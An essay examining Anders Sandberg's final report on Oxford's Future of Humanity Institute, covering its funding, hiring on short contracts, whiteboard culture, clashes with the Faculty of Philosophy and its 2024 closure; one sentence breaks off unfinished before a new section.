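# What Anders Sandberg's Final Report on the Future of Humanity Institute Says About Running a Research Institute

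## The institute and the report

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including dangers that could end or cripple civilisation, technologies that might transform it, and ways to think carefully about both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report, came out with the announcement of the closure. Most of it is a history and a survey of research. A short chapter near the end covers what Sandberg thinks FHI did well, where it failed, and what anyone hoping to build a similar institute should know.

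### Nineteen years of a three-year project

On its first website, in October 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". The wording changed many times afterwards. Sandberg collects the versions in an appendix and finds one bland and a couple boastful. The 2016 version is the most useful to an outsider because it includes a test for choosing topics. A question had to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected by others, and FHI's researchers needed at least some idea of how to get an answer or a new insight.

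FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's book chapter on the institute, a small part of the gift paid for a few people for three years. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research institutes across the university's departments. But FHI was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom had been a postdoctoral fellow, and the Faculty controlled its hiring and grants. The Faculty was a slightly odd place for a group that wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and economists as well as philosophers. FHI had one natural ally nearby, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two shared an office building for years.

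In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. They worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing humans, for example with drugs or devices that improve thinking, partly because an EU grant paid for it. They also wrote about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct early or loses its long-term potential. Around 2010 the enhancement work wound down. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk the year before, and its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Funding rose steeply after that, and FHI added teams on biological risk and AI governance. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

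In 2020 the Faculty halted FHI's hiring and fundraising (the freeze). According to Ough, the hiring freeze began late that year and was occasionally lifted for short periods through negotiation. FHI's largest team left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university has never explained its reasons in detail. The institute closed in April 2024.

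### Effective altruism and longtermism

Two bodies of thought come up constantly in discussions of FHI, and many of the report's readers belong to one or both.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher and an early FHI researcher, was one of its founders. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him start the charity Giving What We Can. Its members give a tenth of their earnings to charities they consider effective. Sandberg singles out a paper in which Ord compared programmes for improving health in poor countries. The programmes' cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who did not prioritise could easily lose 99% of the benefit the money could have bought.

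Effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, and FHI adopted their way of choosing research topics, which was to look for the work with the greatest counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens if you do it and what would have happened anyway. FHI also ran a policy project jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2021 it moved into a building shared with the Centre and like-minded non-profits. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) still lists FHI among the organisations that the charity had been affiliated with and had given advice and, at times, grants.

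Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Sandberg gives a milder formulation, on which the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive now, if one takes a time-neutral perspective. To get from the mild version to the strong one you need some claim about how much is at stake in the future, and that is what Bostrom supplied in a 2003 paper called "Astronomical Waste". The argument goes roughly as follows:

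1. Suppose that value adds up across lives, as utilitarians hold.
2. The reachable universe contains enough resources for an enormous number of good lives, so every year of delay in using them is a very large loss.
3. If humanity dies out before it gets that far, however, it loses all of those lives, and a delay costs very little by comparison.
4. So someone who accepts the first step should care more about avoiding extinction than about speed.

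The paper predates FHI by two years, and Ough traces longtermism to the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome as well as to Bostrom. So FHI was an important early home for the view but not its only source. In the closing statement on FHI's website, its staff claim a part in "the germination" of both longtermism and effective altruism, but do not claim to have invented either.

### The final report and its readers

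Sandberg presents the report as a manifesto in reverse, an epitaph written after everything was over. He also suggests reading it as an oral history by some of FHI's members. FHI self-published it as report 2024-1. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) record in Oxford's research archive gives a deposit date of 12 April, four days before the institute closed. The record lists the peer-review status as "Reviewed (other)" and does not identify the reviewers.

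Sandberg, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, interviewed for his job at FHI in July 2005, started the following January and stayed until it closed, so he saw every phase of the institute. He was a researcher, though, while Bostrom was the director and a succession of administrators handled most of the daily dealings with the Faculty, so some of what he reports about those dealings is probably second-hand. Other people who had worked at FHI gave him input. He warns in the preamble that the perspective is his own, that colleagues would put the emphasis elsewhere, and that the result "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

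The report includes a tribute by Bostrom to the operations staff (the people who ran hiring, grants, events and administration) and his poem about FHI's life inside Oxford. It also includes two paragraphs by an unnamed member on whether anyone could copy the institute. Sandberg quotes nobody from the Faculty.

The report is 92 pages long, and the lessons take up less than four of them, on pages 59 to 62. The history takes up twelve pages, the research topics and concepts about 35, and an appendix of photographs 25. Most lessons are a paragraph or a bullet point long, and hardly any include a figure or a worked case. The limited evidence for them is mostly in the history, about forty pages earlier, and readers have to connect the two themselves.

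The chapter has three parts. Under "What we did well", Sandberg lists a long-term view of research, a willingness to work on pre-paradigmatic topics (those with no agreed methods, journals or academic home yet), a team with varied backgrounds and disciplines, curiosity about other fields, and operations staff who understood the mission. "Where we failed" has three short paragraphs, on relations with the Faculty, communication with the rest of the university, and an internal structure that did not keep up with growth. The last part, "So, you want to start another FHI?", has six bullet points: a focus on the intellectual work and on finding top people, tolerance for eccentrics, short renewable contracts, the qualities FHI valued, the ones it played down, and very few planning meetings. Sandberg then reports the unnamed member's doubts and ends by telling imitators to ask first which topics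 matter.

Sandberg also wrote a companion piece, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a post on his personal blog from the day he handed in his laptop. He describes it as a place for thoughts that did not fit into the report or that came to him later. It is looser and more personal than the report. He explains why he stayed so long (a mixture of "intellectual substance and play"), devotes a section to the office whiteboards as a kind of shared memory, and reflects on how organisations age. He also says, in a single sentence, that FHI's members may have developed a shared model of the world that needed more constant challenge. This criticism is missing from the report's list of failures, though it is a fairly serious one for a research institute, arguably more serious than poor relations with a faculty.

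Many effective altruists will have read the report in a shortened form. On 17 April 2024, the day after the institute closed, a user called Pablo posted *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion board. The post links to the report and reproduces the preamble and all of the lessons chapter except the poem. The forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page lists the post with 224 points and 89 comments. The EA Forum Podcast also carried a reading of it.

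This meant that people could read the lessons without the history behind them, and the replies reflect this. One commenter under Pablo's post had thought FHI's endowment was large enough to last indefinitely, and went to its archived website to find out why it had closed. Another had to quote the grant figures from the full report to point out that FHI still had about £10 million in the bank when the freeze began. Several former staff also commented. Their comments are first-hand evidence, and some are more critical of FHI than Sandberg is.

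### The report as evidence

Sandberg worked at the institute, so he is a strong witness to what people there worked on, how they spent their days and what they believed they were doing. His admissions of failure deserve particular weight, since he plainly loved the place and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was. Ough, who interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff, supports the basic chronology, giving the same three early hires and the same year for the freeze.

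I would be wrong to call that full corroboration, however,

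## How FHI hired, paid for and organised its research

FHI cared more about finding good people and letting them think than about structure, process and plans. Most of Sandberg's practical advice follows from that choice, including his views on funding and his preference for short contracts, the part readers criticised most.

### Generalists and eccentrics

The first grant paid for so few researchers that each had to cover several fields. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom looked first for brainpower, then for people willing and able to work in areas that had no settled method yet. Sandberg fitted this description, and at his interview he explained some neuroscience to the Faculty staff and mentioned that he could design websites, a skill he says was unheard of in Oxford philosophy at the time.

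According to Sandberg, FHI valued insight, intellectual honesty and an interest in other disciplines, and gave little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance or "staying in one's lane". People with these qualities were scarce. Plenty of candidates applied whenever FHI advertised a job, but staff often found them too narrow and not very interested in connecting their work to anyone else's, so FHI started the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to train promising people in-house.

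Curiosity also led FHI's researchers to do things philosophers don't usually do. They gave the pharmacology department technical support, attended insurance conferences and demography workshops, and hosted artists and foreign civil servants. Sandberg wanted operations staff to be curious too. He says most of the really successful ones joined research discussions and helped write papers, and he thinks they needed to understand the institute's aims to do their own jobs well.

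Sandberg uses "tolerance for eccentrics" to mean a protective bubble between odd but gifted people and the university's bureaucracy. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels and FHI to a setting made to fit them, with as few distractions as possible. He himself arrived in the afternoon, worked into the small hours and expected to be left alone. Tanya Singh, who spent five years in senior operations roles and was at times his assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Such a bubble needs somebody outside it to deal with the rest of the university, but Bostrom, the director, was inside it. Sandberg tells imitators, in brackets, not to ignore institutional politics.

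Oxford's rules made it harder to hire this way. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. In the early years FHI also had to satisfy outside academics on its appointment panels, so it needed candidates whose work they would understand. Junior researchers from other fields must have been easier to appoint, since Ough notes that FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

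Sandberg adds that the rules favoured people who had held postdoctoral posts at elite universities. He thinks this hurt minorities, and says that in some instances it practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. This is plausible, because a rule that requires an elite postdoctoral post passes on any disadvantage people faced in getting one. But he gives no cases or numbers, and dropping credentials doesn't by itself make a team diverse, since it leaves more to the judgement and contacts of whoever is hiring. Sandberg, for example, was an excellent hire, but he and Bostrom were both Swedes and both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who wanted to use technology to transform human biology. FHI's doctoral scholarships, which went to students at Oxford, probably did more to widen its range of disciplines. They brought in people from law, engineering,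 clinical medicine and zoology, among other fields.

### Whiteboards instead of meetings

Researchers at FHI did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in conventional academic form eased over the years. They held very few planning meetings and usually met to present research or argue about an idea, often informally.

FHI's researchers kept track of one another's work partly through whiteboards. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg explains that meetings, emails and memos take time and interrupt people, while a large board in a shared room lets anyone walking past see what colleagues are thinking about. Someone would try out a quick calculation or diagram and others would stop to criticise it, which occasionally led to a long collaboration. He adds that people wipe small boards too often, and that a board in a private office doesn't encourage others to join in.

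When FHI moved to larger rooms in the early 2010s, Sandberg insisted on more whiteboards, which ended up spanning 200 degrees. The staff nicknamed them the "whiteboard panopticon". Ough describes some of what they drew there, including what interstellar war would involve and how music might sound with more than one dimension of time. One researcher briefly thought he had solved AI safety and was overjoyed.

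Using large whiteboards is the easiest of Sandberg's lessons to copy, but it only works for people who share a building. FHI's staff had to go home in 2020, and the offices they later moved into had no boards that large. People also need more than a whiteboard to settle who should do what, or how to divide a budget. Sandberg concedes that giving so little weight to structure sometimes backfired, and that an institute needs more structure as it grows.

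Sandberg says "substance and play" kept him at FHI. Substance meant working on questions whose answers would matter a great deal, and trying to build an understanding that others could use. He contrasts this with fashionable fields, where researchers need to claim interesting results quickly. Play meant following an idea because it was fun. FHI's members worked out which equations, written on a pane of glass, stay true when read from the other side, and Sandberg wrote a paper on what would happen if the Earth turned into blueberries. Members also borrowed methods from distant disciplines to see whether they were useful.

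Sandberg doesn't claim that FHI's work was always deep. He writes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that FHI often only identified a promising topic and moved on after its methods failed there. His account is also weaker as evidence because he loved the place and stayed until the end. Most of the people FHI hired left much sooner, and some may have found the same culture aimless or hard to enter.

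### Lasting money and big money

Sandberg argues that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. His reasoning is roughly that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and a pre-paradigmatic topic has none of these. Researchers who depend on such funders must spend part of their time on other work. If the money also runs out quickly, they have to apply again before an unfashionable idea has had time to produce results.

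FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The staff produced the required "deliverables" and tried to use the project to make room for the questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. That is a lot for such a small group, but Sandberg admits that a fair amount of it may have served the grants more than the mission. He quotes an FHI member who wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" because it lacked private money. The member also worried that private donors would then see the less relevant work and decide not to give.

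Later, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers create a shared danger by all relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. The work led to a scoring system for that kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg thinks the research was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which eventually handed it to another collaboration in Oxford.

The sources that he lists for 2005 to 2016 are as follows.

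| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's initial funding, with extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor's supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Total | | about £4.4 million |

This comes to about £400,000 a year. The list omits the ENHANCE money. It also omits $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies) and a €2 million grant from the European Research Council, which together would bring the total to roughly £7 million.

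The best evidence for Sandberg's claim is that Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* between 2009 and 2014, when the Martin School was FHI's main source of money. The large grants came afterwards, partly because of the book. But writing a book mostly takes one author with several free years, while the teams on AI governance and biological risk needed many salaries and grew only once FHI had more money. So the claim seems right while a few people are exploring a topic, but rather less so after that.

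Most of the new money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a £1.6 million general support grant, which FHI planned to use mainly for reserves and new hires. The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years (FHI and the Martin School give the figure as £13.3 million), about three times the listed total for 2005 to 2016.

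A large part of the grant went unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and then the freeze. The terms of the grant made things worse. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy likewise made part of the money conditional on successful hiring. FHI therefore had to hire people to receive the rest of the grant, and it needed the Faculty's cooperation to do so. It also couldn't just pay each person more, because new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay scales.

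Nobody has published how much money was left over. A forum commenter replying to Sandberg's report said there was £10 million in the bank in 2020, but this appears to be a guess, and the funder may never have paid out some of the unspent money.

This doesn't quite prove that long-term funding is better than a large sum. The 2018 package was large and fairly flexible, covering AI, biological risk and broad questions about humanity's long-term strategy, but FHI couldn't use the money to hire staff. FHI also never really had the long-term funding that Sandberg recommends. The Martin School's series of grants came closest, but each ran for only a few years.

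### Short contracts

FHI hired staff on renewable contracts of two or three years. Sandberg says that firing someone at Oxford is basically impossible, so FHI could only part with people who didn't fit by letting their contracts run out. This let it take chances on unusual candidates. He estimates that FHI offered "maybe about 30%" of its hires an extension when their first contract ended. A side effect, he says, was that the system selected people who loved the work over careerists.

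The 30% is a guess, and he doesn't break down the other 70%. Some were presumably risky hires that didn't work out. Others may have had posts tied to a particular grant or found another job before the question came up.

Suppose an institute has 40 people, all on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates. These numbers are invented but realistic.

1. About 13 contracts end each year.
2. If 30% of those people stay, about four remain and nine leave.
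3. The institute must therefore hire about nine people a year just to keep its size.
4. If hiring stops completely, 40 people become about 31 after one year, 21 after two and 12 after three, by which time all the original contracts have ended.

With two-year contracts, 14 people would leave in the first year. In practice the decline would probably be slower, because some of the 40 would already have won one extension and would have a better chance of another. FHI's real numbers also reflect the exceptions to the freeze and the departure of its largest team in 2021. Still, an institute that relies on short contracts can't wait out a long hiring freeze. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg concedes that the short contracts were "not great career-wise" and "really bit us" once FHI could no longer hire. They also made FHI easier to close, since the Faculty only had to let the last contracts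 lapse.

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who commented on the forum post of Sandberg's report, accepts short contracts for untested junior researchers. But he objects that they shut out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who might contribute a lot to an institute but would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. He points out that refusing to take that risk doesn't make someone a careerist. This seems right, and it casts doubt on the side effect that Sandberg likes. A person may accept a two-year contract out of love for the subject, but also because they are young, have no dependants or can count on finding another job. The university's rules already made it hard for FHI to appoint senior people from other disciplines, and the contracts gave those people a reason not to apply.

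A commenter called ClimateDoc went further, writing that short contracts probably cause a lot of mental health problems, and that they put off capable people who can't cope with wondering whether they will need a new job, or even a new career, in two years. If the real problem is that a university can't dismiss anyone, ClimateDoc argued, perhaps the lesson is to set up outside one and offer reasonable security. The comment includes no evidence about FHI's own staff, but it challenges the basis of Sandberg's argument, because an employer that can dismiss people in the ordinary way has much less need for contracts that expire.

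The report also seems to conflict with itself. Sandberg's first lesson is to take a long view of research and stay in the game, yet most of FHI's researchers had two or three years to prove themselves. *Superintelligence* took about five years, and a new hire with a project that long would have had to start it without knowing whether there would be time to finish. A long view is compatible with short stays if a stable core of researchers remains while newer people come and go. FHI worked like this to some extent, with Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord providing continuity for well over a decade. But this depended on repeated renewals, which ended when the Faculty stopped agreeing to them.

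### Two studies of biomedical research

Sandberg cites no outside research for these lessons, but some exists. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared 73 biomedical scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on ordinary government grants. Hughes typically funded its scientists for five years, let them change direction freely, and was lenient at the first review. The government grants usually lasted about three years and paid for a specified project. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that Hughes support raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. The Hughes scientists also had about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published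 before, which suggests they took more risks. This supports Sandberg on long, flexible funding, but it counts against his contracts. The Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five years, by which time most people hired by FHI would have left. Hughes ended support for only 15.5% of its scientists at the first review, and it gave those scientists two more years of money while they looked for other funding. These results call for caution because Hughes didn't choose its scientists at random, all of them were already exceptional and had university posts to fall back on, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on government grants.

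The evidence on how to organise an institute comes from *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002), a case study of Rockefeller University in New York. It draws on a larger project covering about 200 research organisations in four countries, in which Rockefeller had more major biomedical discoveries than any other. Hollingsworth credits its small size, its lack of departments, its freedom from outside rules about credentials, and constant conversation across a moderate variety of disciplines. FHI had, or wanted, most of these. Heinze et al. (2009) also link creative research to small groups and stable sponsorship, in 20 case studies from nanotechnology and human genetics. The Rockefeller findings should be treated with caution, because Hollingsworth measures discovery largely by prizes and a richly endowed laboratory is very different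 from a philosophy institute. On contracts, Rockefeller's early history partly supports Chappell's worry, because senior professors refused to leave secure posts for a risky new institute. The director hired talented outsiders instead, which Hollingsworth thinks benefited the institute. Rockefeller was stricter than FHI with its junior scientists, keeping only about one in twenty. But those it kept could rise to permanent posts, and the director often paid those who left a further year's salary to help them find another job.

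## Where FHI failed: the university and its own growth

FHI had to follow the Faculty's rules, unlike Rockefeller University, which made its own. FHI usually left a few of its own staff to deal with the rules so that the researchers didn't have to think about them. This helped the researchers, but it was hard on the operations staff and did little to improve relations with the Faculty.

### The protective bubble

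When someone at FHI won a small grant, the funder and then the university had to approve it, and the Faculty then had to release the money into FHI's account before anyone could spend it. An FHI administrator handled this last stage, which in one case took 308 emails, counting both those he read and those he wrote. Sandberg reports that this became a joke unit of work, "the Oxford". At five minutes per email, one Oxford is about 26 hours, or more than three working days.

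The administrator was Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who first came to FHI as a volunteer doing office chores. He confirmed the number in a comment on the forum post of Sandberg's report. This is a single case, and probably an extreme one. Nobody has published figures for an ordinary grant or for another Oxford institute.

Operations staff did the same kind of work for hiring, visas and conferences. In his tribute to them, Bostrom describes Andrew Snyder-Beattie working through his inbox on weekends and Tanya Singh working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn wrote that this sounds like exaggeration but isn't. Ough says only that Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days.

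Flynn wrote that the sacrifices later had "terrible consequences" for people's health, families and sometimes careers, and that he wanted to discourage others from making them. He was still grateful for them, because he thought they had kept FHI alive long enough for its work to spread. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined FHI as an administrator in 2011 and stayed for four years, agreed strongly. He recalled that people praised colleagues for working absurd hours instead of fixing whatever made the hours necessary, and said this was one reason he left.

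Such a bubble hides the problem from the people best placed to solve it. Bostrom says that even FHI's researchers probably never fully appreciated what went on behind the scenes. A director who sees the grants arrive and the conferences happen has little reason to spend time with the Faculty. The bubble also depends on a few exceptional people. When Singh left in June 2022, the Faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), the book that contains the chapter on FHI.

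Sandberg advises hiring operations staff who understand the mission and join in the research. Someone who knows why a visitor or a grant matters can judge which requests are worth fighting for. Some can also do research. Snyder-Beattie, for example, was the first author of a 2019 paper that used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. But people who believe they are helping to save humanity will also work hours that an ordinary administrator would refuse, so an institute that follows this advice probably needs a firm limit on hours.

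### Politics and communication

Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". He argues that an institute's incentives must align with those of the larger organisation it belongs to, and that both sides must recognise that they do.

One forum reader asked why FHI had to manage its relationship with Oxford at all, since it brought the university both money and prestige. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led FHI's Research Scholars Programme, replied that FHI drew on Oxford's prestige at first and would give back more later. If he is right, the incentives did align in the long run. But the Faculty's administrators had the extra work immediately, while the prestige came later and went mostly to the university as a whole.

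FHI's second admitted failure was communication. Sandberg says the institute made several serious missteps with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take a message, but he gives no examples. He recommends finding "friendly local translators". The incidents Ough collected are mostly petty. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty ended up paying the monthly bill.

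A more serious candidate is FHI's request that Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, ask the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received. They may have thought of it as a funder explaining what its grantee needed, but the Faculty could easily have seen it as a rich donor going over its head.

### Journal papers and useful ideas

Some friction would have remained even with better manners, because FHI and the Faculty judged academic work differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The gap widened as FHI became better known and its funders attached fewer conditions.

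Some outsiders sympathised with the Faculty. When fans listed FHI's most important ideas on the forum, one reader pointed out that a typical philosophy faculty would see a short list of papers for nearly two decades of work, though the list left out most of what FHI published. In another forum thread, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter complained that the line between research and activism had blurred, citing FHI's proposal for a national institute for biological security. That example is weak because, as someone replied, social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, many of them far more controversial.

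FHI and the Faculty also disagreed about hiring. Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty expects someone to teach ancient philosophy for 40 years and then be replaced by someone else who teaches it, whereas FHI wanted to change its staff as its questions changed. This is a caricature, but it suggests why the Faculty might have been slow without any ill will. A department with students to teach needs to fill much the same posts year after year and has good reason to choose carefully.

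The clearest example of the harm comes from the pandemic. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept. This was partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he began to worry about the other risks FHI studied.

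Some FHI staff believe that delays like this led to deaths. Nobody can check that, since it depends on what governments would have done with the forecasts. The same rules might have stopped any Oxford research group, so the case doesn't show that the Faculty was hostile. It does give a group that may need to act within weeks a reason to keep a legal entity outside a university.

### The freeze and the failed rescues

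FHI's staff had some idea of what was coming. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them, and many people suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Somebody else suggested that too much of FHI's work stayed in private documents and had no wider effect, and this apparently happened to the list too.

Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened after a new chair took over the Faculty in 2018. The chair declined to comment. Bostrom remembers 2019 and 2020 as a period of new rules and procedures, all meant "to throw sand into the gears", and he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI then. The freeze came in 2020, and every former staff member Ough interviewed believed it was meant to throttle FHI's work.

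The Faculty's restrictions seem to have been aimed at FHI in particular. Many employers stopped hiring that year because of the pandemic, but the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same Faculty, reported in late 2021 that it had grown continuously since 2018 and had 15 full-time researchers.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university, and that this had hurt FHI. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it had set FHI back by about a year with the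 university.

Cotton-Barratt's letter is better evidence than most of what people have written since. He wrote it more than two years before FHI closed, when he hoped to improve the institute, so hindsight about the closure can't have shaped it. He was also senior enough to know how FHI was run. Bostrom's reply discusses the damage the letter did but doesn't answer its criticism.

The senior staff considered leaving Bostrom in charge of research and giving the management to a chief executive, which would have dealt with Cotton-Barratt's main complaint. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, and they discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. None of these changes happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but they have offered no proof. FHI's AI governance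 team, its largest, left on its own in 2021.

In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. In public the university has said only that it decided to close FHI after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research, and that it recognises the institute's contribution. A spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that this had been a "difficult decision".

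A racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996 may also have contributed to the closure. He published it with an apology in January 2023, and the university suspended him during an inquiry. In August, the inquiry concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and it can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before he published it.

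### Who was to blame

Flynn wrote on the forum that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed. When a reader wondered whether "garden variety incompetence" explained the closure, he replied that he would expect so, but on Bostrom's side, and that it was probably the biggest single cause. He later said that he stood by the claim but had borrowed the reader's phrase out of frustration with a one-sided story.

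Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that when he arrived in 2011, people at FHI regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, as long as FHI followed a procedure it had been ignoring or told somebody who needed to know. By skipping these steps, FHI had been making a lot of extra work for the administrator. Once the meetings began, the administrator often worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and he once gave up Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

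Ó hÉigeartaigh advises that an institute pursuing strange research should be easy to deal with in everything else. Another forum user objected that FHI had done better work than similar institutes that looked more respectable, partly because Bostrom refused to compromise. On this view, a director who gives way on procedure will eventually give way on ideas.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the objection conflated intellectual independence, following the host's procedures, and staying on good terms with its officials. He thought Bostrom had been right to defend FHI's independence, even if that had some downsides. But he remembered many of the fights being about other things, even fonts and expensive cups, and they used up goodwill that FHI needed for the fights that mattered. He accepted that the same stubbornness drove both kinds of fight, but wished Bostrom had used it more selectively. After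 talking privately to other people from FHI, his critic became more sympathetic and agreed that a lack of practicality had hurt both FHI and the university.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn disagree partly because they were at FHI at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked there from 2011 to 2015, and Flynn was there during the expansion that followed. A monthly meeting may well have been enough in 2011 but hopeless by 2020, and Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects the friction was too entrenched by then. He also concedes that Oxford behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect of such an old and large institution. Flynn divides the blame differently but says people should take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously.

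The Faculty ended FHI by stopping its hiring and then letting the contracts lapse. But the story of the monthly meetings is hard to reconcile with the idea that Oxford was impossible to work with from the start. In that story, which is one man's recollection and a flattering one, FHI changed its behaviour and the Faculty then changed its own. Oxford also announced a new lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI in the same Faculty within four months of the closure, so the subject can't have been the whole problem.

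### Growth without structure

Hollingsworth counted small size among Rockefeller's advantages, but Sandberg calls the years just before the pandemic, when FHI had around 40 staff, a high point in many respects. Research meetings were standing room only, and he often didn't reach his office because someone drew him into a conversation. He adds that it was a miracle the operations staff kept things on track as well as they did.

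Sandberg admits that FHI failed by keeping its early, informal way of working for too long. A director and three researchers form six pairs, so they can all easily know what the others are doing. Forty people form 780 pairs, which is too many for that. Unless some people have fixed responsibilities, every unsettled question goes to the director.

Sandberg thinks the change is hard to make without creating a bureaucracy or leaving too much to the people at the top, and he says FHI "somewhat failed" at it. He doesn't say what went wrong. FHI let people set up their own research groups with wide autonomy, so it seems to have delegated research quite freely, but going by Cotton-Barratt's letter, Bostrom found it hard to hand over management. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar and a severe critic of FHI's work, told Ough that stubbornness is a good quality in a philosopher but not necessarily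 in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics.

Growth also made FHI more dependent on the Faculty. Because contracts were short, a bigger staff meant more posts to renew or refill each year, which made more work for the Faculty's administrators. Ough says FHI was by then larger than the Faculty that housed it. But size can't have started the trouble, since Ó hÉigeartaigh found relations in a bad state in 2011, when FHI was small. A small institute with the same habits would probably have annoyed the Faculty less and lasted longer, but it would have had no room for the teams on AI governance and biological risk.

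### A more conventional institute in the same Faculty

GPI, the obvious comparison, opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and longtermism was its first main subject. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called it probably the closest thing to FHI at Oxford. But GPI worked in a way a philosophy department could recognise. Its staff published in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, held academic workshops and named lectures, and trained young economists who went on to places like Stanford and MIT.

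People who blamed Bostrom for FHI's troubles used to cite GPI as proof that an institute like FHI could work well with Oxford. Others replied that GPI's research was much closer to ordinary academic work, so its success didn't show that FHI could have done the same. Ough also noted that GPI had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy.

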